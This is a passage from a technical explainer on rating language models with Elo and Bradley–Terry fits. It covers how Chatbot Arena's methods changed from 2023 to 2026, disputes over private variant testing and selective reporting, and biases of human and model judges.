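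Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking with (Un)Certainty*, found the same pattern in a simulation with 200 players, 50 exercises and a K equivalent to 43. All ratings started equal, reached the true spread after about a fifth of the games and then kept spreading. The order of the ratings stayed intact, but the predicted win rates became less accurate. *Tracking a multitude of abilities as they develop* explains that probabilities above one half become too high and those below it too low.

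The effect was much smaller in practice. Hofman and colleagues also examined Math Garden, a Dutch system for practising arithmetic, where Bolsinova and colleagues put the increase in the standard deviation at about 3% after four years. That increase would widen a 200-point gap to 206 points. They suggest that real systems drift less because many reduce K over time, especially for exercises.

#### Separating the rating from the choice of opponent

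Bolsinova and colleagues propose giving every competitor two ratings. Odd-numbered answers update one rating and even-numbered answers update the other. The system chooses each opponent using the rating it isn't about to update, so a chance error in one rating can't influence which opponents are used to update that same rating. The published rating is the average of the two.

This stopped the spread in the simulations. The average bias was equivalent to 13 Elo points, close to the 11 points under random selection with ordinary Elo. But each answer updates only one of the two ratings, and the ratings took about five times as long to settle as under random selection.

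In a system called Urnings, Hofman and colleagues use a different correction that sometimes rejects a rating update. Suppose the system had a 2% chance of choosing the current pair, and the proposed ratings would reduce that chance to 1%. The correction then accepts the update half the time. Like inverse-probability weighting, it requires known selection probabilities.

For language models, the risk is greatest when a leaderboard publishes online Elo ratings, uses a large K and pairs models by those ratings. Holding a few well-measured models at fixed ratings would anchor the scale, as the fixed exercises did. A leaderboard that publishes a full Bradley–Terry fit avoids this feedback because each refit recomputes the ratings from all the votes, including those from before a model's lucky streak. It can still use quick online ratings to choose the next pair, as long as it records the probability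 of each choice.

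## What a live leaderboard shows: Arena from 2023 to 2026

Chatbot Arena published online Elo ratings from its launch in May 2023 until December of that year. The project later left LMSYS to become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Since 2023 its organisers have replaced the rating method and the confidence intervals, and changed the weight of each vote and part of how they collect votes. They have usually explained why.

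### Online Elo and 1,000 reshufflings

The first ratings varied considerably, so LMSYS tried to find a K small enough to keep ratings stable but large enough for a strong new model to climb quickly. It eventually met both goals by averaging the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes.

LMSYS also used the spread of the 1,000 runs as its confidence intervals, and later acknowledged that these were too wide. That spread depends on K rather than on the number of votes, so at K = 4 every model would get an interval of about ±37 points. A Bradley–Terry fit would give about ±21 for PPLX-7B-Online, which had 1,041 votes in December 2023, and about ±5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, which had 15,974.

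### The Bradley–Terry fit and separate versions

By December 2023 the group had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. On these votes, online Elo and the Bradley–Terry fit gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit mainly improved the confidence intervals, which became wider for new models with few votes and narrower for the rest.

LMSYS also began rating versions of a hosted model separately because of the move to a fit. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were only 6 points apart. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 was much larger, so LMSYS put the older one back online to investigate. After 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) still ranked the older version higher, in 307th place, with the newer one in 318th.

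Arena has since applied the principle more widely. Claude Opus 5, for instance, has separate entries for two levels of reasoning effort. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026, using only votes from 1 July onwards.

### Reweighting and faster intervals

In July 2025 Arena replaced bootstrapping with a formula for calculating its confidence intervals, which gave nearly the same results in a fraction of the computing time. It also began weighting each battle (its word for a comparison) in inverse proportion to how often that pair of models had met. A vote on a pair that has met 50 times therefore counts 100 times as much as one on a pair that has met 5,000 times.

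Arena used weighting to represent new and retired models fairly, since they have fewer votes. As expected from weighting theory, this widened the intervals and produced more ties in the ranking, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the one for questions about images.

Arena also discards some votes before it fits the ratings. Since July 2025 it has capped the votes it counts on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which users try to identify the model, and since September 2025 it has excluded people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

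LMArena computes all its leaderboards with *Arena-Rank*, an open-source program that performs the fit, the reweighting and the interval calculation. It runs more than 30 times as fast as the previous code.

### Reading the rank spread

Next to each model's position, Arena shows a rank spread, the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. Arena defines the two ends for a model M as follows:

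- Best rank = 1 + the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above M's.
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose intervals end above the bottom of M's.

The second count must exclude M itself, because the upper end of M's interval is always above its lower end. The top of the text leaderboard Arena published in mid-November 2026 is a convenient example.

| Position and company | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
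|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Google | 1526 ± 10 | 1516 to 1536 | 1 to 3 |
| 2, Google | 1522 ± 5 | 1517 to 1527 | 1 to 3 |
| 3, Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 1505 to 1517 | 1 to 8 |
| 4, Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 1501 to 1513 | 3 to 10 |

No other interval starts above 1536, so the leader's best rank is 1. Two other intervals end above 1516, so its worst rank is 3. For the Anthropic model, two intervals start above 1513, which makes its best rank 3. (Some other entries depend on differences smaller than the rounding.)

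Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. The first and fourth models are tied by that definition because both could be third, but their confidence intervals don't overlap. Comparing scores and intervals directly is therefore more useful for choosing between two particular models.

The number of votes has a large effect on the spread. Two models further down both scored 1485. One had 43,925 votes and a spread of 13 to 34, while the other had 3,995 votes and a spread of 9 to 50.

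*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) compared this simple method with a stricter procedure that limits the chance of even one wrong rank interval anywhere in the table. On about 140,000 public Arena votes, the two gave identical rank ranges for the top nine models. This is partly because requiring two intervals not to overlap is a demanding test. If two models are equally good and have independent errors of the same size, their intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time.

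### Votes from converted chats

Arena also lets people chat with a single model of their choice. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and since 12 May votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards. The converted sessions bring in more votes per day, but their prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve programming.

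The new votes had two biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry fit, the technique it already used to adjust for the style of answers. In natural units, the corrected model can be written as

E = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ + δ × c)))

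The term γ is the advantage of being on the left and applies only to converted chats. The variable c is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier model, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates γ and δ together with the ratings. If the left-hand answer won 53% of battles between equal models, γ would be 0.12, or 21 Elo points.

The company bias is more serious for a ranking than the left-side bias. If the program assigns sides at random, every model is on the left about half the time. But people choose which model to chat with, so companies with popular models would benefit from the company bias more often. A single δ assumes that this advantage is the same for every company.

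Converted chats also produce no ties, because Arena ignores sessions in which the user skips the vote. The lack of ties can spread scores further apart. When Arena leaves ties out of the text leaderboard, the top score rises from 1526 to 1550 and the gap between first and ninth place grows from 29 points to 35.

### Which models meet

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April 2026, describes the chance of sampling a public model as "typically uniform", but Arena shows new and leading models more often. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

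Arena lists a public model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the rating's confidence interval is about ±22 points. Arena may retire a model, for example when a newer one appears in the same series or when several companies offer cheaper and better ones.

LMSYS's interval-shrinking rule doesn't appear in this policy. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) analyses 1.8 million public Arena votes from before mid-August 2024 and notes that nobody has published the rule in force at the time.

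#### Does reweighting remove the bias?

According to Arena's policy, reweighting keeps scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". Unless win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this is true only if every pair of models has some chance of being compared.

On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard had 427 models, which form 90,951 pairs. The 9.2 million votes would come to about 102 per pair if Arena had spread them evenly, but many pairs can never have been compared, because the list still includes models from 2023, such as StableLM and Dolly, that Arena retired long before most of the current ones existed.

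The three-model cycle from the discussion of weighting shows how retiring a model can distort the ratings. With equal weights, A was 24 points above C. Now suppose Arena retires C before A arrives, so the only votes compare A with B and B with C. A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time, so the fit puts A 141 points above C. That gap implies A would beat C 69% of the time, but A would actually lose 55% of the time. Reweighting can't correct the error because there are no A–C votes to reweight.

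Arena explained in August 2025 that it still uses battles between retired and current models to estimate the current models' strengths. A retired model therefore keeps its existing links in the comparison graph but gains no new ones.

A second problem is that the mix of prompts changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found from Arena's data that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model retired in 2023 has a score based on the older mix.

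Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model while the mix of tasks changes, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Most of the first 1,000 battles used the first task, and the next 1,000 moved towards the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking. If all the early battles had used the first task and all the later ones the second, B would have beaten D 55% of the time with D present throughout, a lead of 35 rating points, and 90% of the time with D retired halfway, a lead of 382 points. Weighting the results by how often each pair met can't correct for this, because D's results on the second task are missing.

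In another simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, Singh and colleagues restricted which pairs could meet until the comparison graph was sparse or disconnected. The fit then put four of the models in the wrong order. The team argues that retiring models could have this effect on Arena, but they did not show that its real graph was disconnected. The more immediate risk is that most of the evidence about how old models compare with new ones comes from a few pairs.

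### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 companies or research groups, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. The team started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors.

The first measurement was how often each company's models appeared in battles. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of all battles, compared with 22% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka. These figures come from a sample of about 5,800 battles over three months, or about 65 a day. With so few battles, a model whose true share was 20% would reach 30% or more on about one day in 40, so the highest figures are probably somewhat inflated. But chance alone can't account for the tenfold difference between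 Reka and Google or OpenAI.

Appearing more often doesn't raise a model's expected score, but it does narrow the confidence interval, which becomes about a third as wide with ten times as many votes. Frequent appearances also give the model's company more of the questions that Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data. Companies that serve their own models see every prompt sent to them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

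To test how useful such data might be, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures with different shares of Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts with a language model as judge, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when trained on the mixture with 70% Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

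The study also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share that had almost stopped appearing was 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for models with public weights.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is best known for its finding on private tests. It identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta just before the launch of Llama 4, and ten from Google, by asking anonymous models who had made them. This method can misattribute some models. A company could test many variants and then publish only the score of the one it released. The NeurIPS version of the paper adds that Meta released one model, which took second place.

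### How much the best of several scores gains

Suppose a company tests 27 identical variants, all with a true rating of 1200. After 1,000 votes each, their scores have a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true rating, so the company can expect its highest-scoring variant to score about 1222. The table gives this gain from luck for different numbers of variants.

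| Identical variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

In mid-November 2026, 22 points separated the first model from the fifth. A gain of that size changes win rates only slightly, but it could decide which company leads on launch day.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the real leaderboard twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Their intervals were about ±21 points, so the 17-point difference is only 1.1 standard errors. This is ordinary noise, which a company could exploit by reporting the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, about 2.2 standard errors apart, which suggests that at least part of that gap was real.

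The paper's simulation produced much larger gains than luck alone would. One section's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while its text gives about 50 points from 20. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the noise from limited votes has a standard deviation of 11 points, the variants' true ratings must have one of about 24. In that case, about 42 of the 50 points reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other 8 are luck.

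The 8 points disappear as new votes come in. The 42 points remain because the company has found the variant that Arena's users like best, though it may not be the best variant for other purposes.

### Arena's reply and the rules since

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gains depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The 14 points in the table are close enough to support Arena's estimate of how much luck adds, and ties, which reduce the noise, would explain some of the difference.

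The company also correctly pointed out that the intervals of the two identical models overlapped, and that the training experiment had used Arena-Hard, not live votes. The experiment shows that training on Arena's prompts improves results on similar prompts scored by a model judge, but it doesn't show how many leaderboard points a company would gain.

Another disagreement was largely about which models count as open. Arena objected to a claim that open-source models accounted for only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. In the revised paper, fully open-source models have 8.9% of the data and models with public weights but more restrictive terms have 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

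On favouritism, the company replied that any developer could test as many variants as its system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It said it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give users a better experience. Its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but it promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had left this unclear. The software developer Simon Willison commented that it is no surprise that companies end up at the top if they can test dozens of models and pick the highest scorers.

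In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for models that it had tested anonymously before their release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive, though the policy doesn't specify a number. Arena's original proposal required 2,000 new votes but applied only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. If the old votes stay in the fit, a 22-point gain from 1,000 early votes falls to about 5 points after 3,000 new ones.

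Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. Once it starts testing a public model, it won't pause or cancel the test, and it publishes the score. But it still gives the results for unreleased models only to the developer, who can withdraw a model at any time. Arena has not adopted the permanent record of every score or the fixed limit on private variants (for example, three at a time) that Singh and colleagues asked for.

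### The maths leaderboard

Arena's overall text ranking is its most precise because it uses all the votes. Rankings for particular subjects use far fewer. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent and colleagues cite the maths leaderboard of October 2026, where the top model could have held any rank from 1 to 29. The top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each.

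By 22 November, Arena (2026) had 726,401 maths votes on 410 models, about 8% of its text votes. Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,537 points, 7 ahead of the next model. A new model with 4,000 votes overall would have only about 300 maths votes and an interval of nearly ±40 points. In the overall ranking a week or so earlier, 22 models were within 40 points of the top. We would therefore expect a rank range of about 1 to 29 for a recent model in a category of this size.

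Old and new models can have very different intervals in the same category. In another of Arena's subject rankings, the leader had 605 votes and an interval of ±25, while the fifth-place model had 14,330 votes and an interval of ±6.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can run Arena's code on the votes it has released to check the ratings and intervals, or drop a handful of those votes to see whether the leader changes. But Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, and Singh and colleagues found that it removes battles with private models from the public files. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the current leaderboard in full or count how many variants each company tried.

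It is hard to tell what any one change did to Arena's ranking because the models, users, questions, filters and weights all changed between 2023 and 2026, often at the same time. The December 2023 comparison of online Elo with a Bradley–Terry fit is more informative than most because LMSYS used the same votes for both. There is no such comparison for how pairs were chosen, because nobody knows how people would have voted in battles that never took place.

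New votes could fill part of that gap. Many retired models have public weights, so Arena could run them again, match them at random with current models, and check whether the results agree with the published scores. LMSYS did something similar on a small scale when it brought back the older GPT-4 in 2023.

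## Evidence on whether ratings track quality

A model's rating summarises how often judges, whether people or models, preferred its outputs to those of a particular pool of opponents on the prompts people happened to enter. Changing the opponents, prompts or judges can change the rating even if the model stays the same.

The choice of prompts alone can greatly change the rating gap between two models. LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations, which correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 Elo points. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. The overall gap between the two models therefore depends on how many users ask about code and how many about films.

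*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that Elo's prediction errors can rise quickly when someone adds near-copies of a competitor to the pool.

A rating also doesn't measure absolute quality, because one of two bad answers can still win. Arena has a "both are bad" button, but Elo can't lower both ratings at once. Counting the vote as a tie barely changes the ratings of two evenly rated models, and excluding it, as Moondra and colleagues did, leaves both ratings unchanged. A leaderboard could supply this missing information by publishing how often each model gets a "both are bad" vote.

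LMSYS acknowledged that its votes measure helpfulness but not safety. A user who asks for dangerous instructions may well vote for the model that supplies them.

### Transitive and additive strengths

Elo gives each model a single rating, which assumes that strengths are transitive (if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A tends to beat C) and additive (the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C). Strengths can be transitive without being additive, and Elo may then rank the models in the wrong order.

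Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give a family of three-player examples. In one, model 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and model 2 beats model 3 90% of the time. Model 1 is the best in the sense that it beats each of the others more often than not, but a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks model 2 first, 63 points above model 1 and 201 above model 3.

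| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate the ratings imply |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 55% | 41% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 55% | 69% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 90% | 76% |

Model 2 ranks first because it has the higher average win rate, (45% + 90%)/2 or 67.5%, compared with 55% for model 1. If model 1 beats both rivals with probability γ and model 2 beats model 3 with probability δ, model 2 ranks first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. That threshold is 0.65 at γ = 0.55 and 0.8 at γ = 0.6, and the reversal can't happen once γ reaches two thirds. More votes don't help, because the ratings are already fitted to the correct win rates and can't represent them.

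Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each competitor two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−v_A × v_B × (u_A − u_B)))

A competitor with a high v reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. In the example, strengths of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.09, 2 and 1 reproduce all three win rates. Model 1 has the greatest strength but very low consistency, so its win rate stays close to 50% against any opponent.

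The team hid 20% of the win rates from a range of games and tried to predict them. Their method beat Elo by the widest margin in games with many cycles, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker. In online chess between strong players, the fitted strengths were fully transitive when the team kept only pairs with more than 80 games. The second number makes the results harder to read as a ranking, especially when the game isn't transitive.

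(Boubdir and colleagues' reported failure of transitivity was a different problem, which came from the starting ratings.)

### When the order survives a wrong model

Real votes probably never follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so the practical question is how much the departures matter. Tang, Wang and Jin (*Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, 2025) tested Bradley–Terry on eight sets of results, including 1.49 million Arena votes on 129 language models. They split each set in half, fitted ratings to the first half, then fitted the second half twice, once with ordinary ratings and once with extra predictors built from the first half. If Bradley–Terry holds, the ordinary ratings already contain everything useful, so the extra predictors should add only noise.

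The test rejected Bradley–Terry on all eight sets. The evidence from Arena was the weakest, with a p-value of 0.001, and the team found it only after a test using their standard predictors had not rejected Bradley–Terry. With 1.49 million votes, a test can also detect departures from Bradley–Terry that are too small to matter to anyone choosing a chatbot.

The predictions suggest that the departures on Arena are indeed small. Tang and colleagues scored each method by its average log loss, which is 0.693 for someone who always predicts 50% and lower for better predictions. Elo scored 0.6607. A version that gives each model several numbers, so that it can represent cycles, scored 0.6611, and a separate win rate for every pair scored 0.6619. The extra flexibility didn't improve the predictions. (The last method has to learn thousands of win rates from scratch, so its near-tie with Elo doesn't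 prove that Elo's assumptions are right.)

All three scores are also close to 0.693. Ratings are informative about averages over thousands of votes but barely help predict how the next person will vote, partly because many votes are ties.

The team explains Elo's success by splitting its total loss into two parts. The first is the loss from the best possible fixed ratings, which is higher when Bradley–Terry is wrong. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from learning the ratings along the way. Elo has few numbers to learn, so its regret is low. In simulations that broke the Bradley–Terry assumption, Elo predicted well with 1,000 players and about 200 games each. With 100 players and about 2,000 games each, the more flexible methods had enough data to predict better than Elo in some cases.

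Ratings that predict results well can still put competitors in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues prove that when all pairs are equally likely to be sampled, a Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited data ranks competitors by their average win rate, even if the Bradley–Terry assumptions are false. That order is correct under strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a better competitor to do at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. The three-model example breaks this condition because model 1 beats model 3 less often than model 2 does, although the better model in each pair still usually beats the worse one.

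The guarantee also requires every pair of models to get the same number of votes. Otherwise, the order can be wrong even under strong stochastic transitivity, much as uneven sampling reversed the order in the earlier three-model cycle.

### Voters who want different things

Arena's ratings describe an average voter. If German speakers and Thai speakers prefer different models, the average may suit neither group.

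Moondra and colleagues argue that this happens. The votes they analyzed covered 52 models and came from conversations in 116 languages. Of the decisive votes, 72% cancel out because another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came 52nd among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. Ratings fitted to a single language were two orders of magnitude more spread out than the global ratings.

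Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If every voter has the same tastes and the better model in each pair wins 64% of the time, 36 of every 100 votes go to the weaker model and cancel 36 votes for the stronger one, so 72% of votes cancel without any disagreement between groups. The team's claim that the global top 50 are nearly indistinguishable also rests on a mistake. The team used powers of e to convert a 50-point gap into a 53% win rate, but Arena's scale uses powers of 10, which gives 57%.

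Small group sizes could also explain the large spread within languages. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. In a group that small, many models have never lost or never won, which can make their fitted ratings extreme. The team measured how well each group's ratings predicted the same votes it had used to fit them, which favours small groups. Randomly formed groups did show less spread, but that comparison is fair only if they were as small as the language groups.

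As a remedy, the paper proposes a "portfolio" of several rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough probability, and a portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. But the portfolio's best ranking is picked separately for each vote, after the winner is known. A ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote between models whose ratings are far enough apart, even if the votes were random.

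Language probably matters, since models differ in how well they write Thai or Arabic, but these numbers don't measure how much. A better test would fit one ranking to half the Thai votes and check whether it predicts the other half better than the global ranking does.

#### The same votes from two different populations

More pairwise votes can't settle the question either. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations of users that produce identical win rates for every pair of models. In the first, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse, with f first. In the second, users are split among ten rankings, all of which put a, b or c first.

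In both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins 60% of the time in every pair, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from a to f. The top three models include every user's favourite in the second population. In the first, they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

The paper measures this problem with a criterion called local stability. A top-k list is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any one outside model to all k models on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. That is more than one third, so the top three are not locally stable. Replacing c with f makes the list stable.

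To see whether this could happen on Arena, the team simulated users from real votes on the top 20 models. Each simulated user belonged to one of 20 prompt categories and had a ranking close to that category's Bradley–Terry ranking. When users' rankings stayed very close to their category's, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five. With moderate variation it did so only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it didn't do so at all. The result depends on assuming that a person who asks about code always wants a good coder, though real users ask about several things.

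Haghtalab and colleagues also designed rankings that stayed stable in all these simulations, but these rankings require several comparisons from each user. The researchers proved only that the share of users who prefer a model outside the top k is at most roughly 64/k, which sets no limit for a top ten because 64/10 is greater than 1.

### What judges reward

Ratings can reflect something other than accuracy if judges don't notice errors, even when everyone wants accurate answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, then checked and edited them by hand. Each answer had 12 versions, some with factual errors and some with spelling or grammar mistakes, at lengths of about 100 or 50 words. They treated each version as a separate competitor and calculated Elo ratings with K = 32, averaged over 10,000 random orders.

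Four kinds of judge compared the answers: 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4 and Claude-1. The table shows how many points lower the judges rated each flawed answer than the correct 100-word answer.

| Judge | Half the length | About three major factual errors | Grammar mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 121 | 66 | 76 |
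| Experts | 133 | 270 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 621 | 711 |
| Claude-1 | 268 | 341 | 416 |

Crowd workers lowered their ratings almost twice as much when a correct answer was cut in half as when several major errors were added. The errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The crowd rated the long answers with major errors at 1025 and the short correct ones at 970, while the experts rated them at 892 and 1029.

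The crowd's result is fairly secure. Each version appeared in 880 comparisons, so if the comparisons are independent, the gap between two versions has an error of about 17 points. The experts made only 200 comparisons in total, so the corresponding error is about 85 points, and their 137-point preference for the short correct answers could be partly due to chance.

The two models marked answers down heavily for factual errors, but even more for bad grammar. In GPT-4's comparisons, long answers with several minor errors also scored 110 points higher than short correct ones. GPT-4 sometimes identified the errors in an answer and still chose it.

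Wu and Aji suggest separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 a better judge of factual accuracy but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' judgments, perhaps because asking people to rate accuracy doesn't make them check facts.

#### Style control

Style control is a statistical adjustment that costs less than better judges and uses the same technique as Arena's corrections for converted chats. It adds a term β × z to the rating difference in the Bradley–Terry fit, where z is how much longer A's answer is than B's. Further terms can cover headings, lists or bold type. The adjusted ratings estimate how often each model would win if both answers had the same style.

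Katoch and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to MT-Bench, combining pairwise verdicts with separate scores for each answer. They estimated β at 0.163 per standard deviation of length, or about 28 Elo points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 47. If a model leads by 70 points and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rival's, style control cuts the lead to 42 points and the implied win rate from 60% to 56%.

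The adjustment works only if lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If every model wrote answers of its own fixed length, the fit couldn't separate a preference for long answers from a preference for the models that write them. A more basic problem is that length can be part of quality. A good explanation may need 300 words, and style control then removes credit the model earned.

Style control doesn't correct for factual errors either. It makes no adjustment between two answers of the same length and format, even if one of them is factually wrong.

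#### Biases of model judges

Language models are cheap judges, but their verdicts can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that this is closely associated with position bias, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first. Cycles are a particular problem for benchmarks such as AlpacaEval that compare every model with one baseline, because they make a model's larger margin over the baseline poor evidence that it would beat a rival with a smaller margin.

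The paper instead had the judge compare every pair and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. With a correction for length, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.684 to 0.863, which was 0.042 higher than AlpacaEval's correlation with its own length correction. That makes the judge a better stand-in for Arena's voters. But if the voters overlook factual errors, a judge could get closer to their ranking by overlooking them too.

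Katoch and colleagues also estimated how much judges favour models from their own company. The effect was 0.411, or 71 Elo points, which would turn an even match into a 60% win rate, but they give no interval for it. They estimate that answers in first position lose about 29 points. The printed interval for this effect includes zero but isn't symmetrical around the estimate, so a minus sign is probably missing.

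Correcting for all the biases together changed the order of about one in ten pairs of models. Removing a judge's favouritism should lower the ratings of models from its own company, but the paper reports that these models received the largest upward corrections. Until someone explains this, the estimated sizes of the biases are more useful than the corrected ranking. It's also hard to tell favouritism from real quality without judges from several companies, because a GPT-4 judge may prefer GPT-4's answers when they are in fact better.

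### How often users agree with experts

To check its voters' judgments, LMSYS asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers from 160 random battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

Users agreed with these experts 72% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. LMSYS concluded that the users' votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the gap between the two rates to users making mistakes or missing factual errors. Most of the disagreement between experts, it said, came from prompts with no single right answer.

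The agreement percentages overstate the voters' reliability, because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than both opponents. If two people independently choose the stronger model 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of battles. The last column applies this calculation to the published win rates, ignoring ties.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Agreement expected from win rates alone |
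|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Users and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Users and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

In the first row, users and the expert agreed no more often than two people would if they shared only a general preference for GPT-4-Turbo. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that users can recognise a much better model, but it provides little evidence about whether they can distinguish two nearly equal models, as ranking the top of a leaderboard requires.

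Users also understated the difference. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the users' verdicts, a lead of about 254 Elo points, and in 89% and 87% of the experts' verdicts, leads of about 370 and 329 points. Users and experts ranked the two models in the same order, but the users' gap was smaller, as one would expect if some voters miss errors or click carelessly.

Wu and Aji found much less agreement on individual answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.08 between crowd workers and experts, and 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1. This was a harder test because the answers being compared all came from the same model and many differed only in small errors. Both GPT-4 and Claude-1 could be penalizing bad grammar, so their higher agreement doesn't show that their judgments were right.

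### Ratings for single hypotheses

Elo can also rank untested ideas, which are the hardest to check by outside means. Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025), runs an Elo tournament among the scientific hypotheses it generates. Each hypothesis starts at 1200. A language model compares them in pairs, using a simulated debate for the top-ranked ones and a shorter comparison for the rest. The system is more likely to match similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new and highly rated ones.

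The team checked these ratings on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was correct about 78% of the time. This is useful evidence that tournament ratings can track the quality of reasoning about settled science. It is less informative about new hypotheses, because the judge can't have learned which of them are true. The choice of pairs also carries the small-sample risk described earlier for adaptive sampling.

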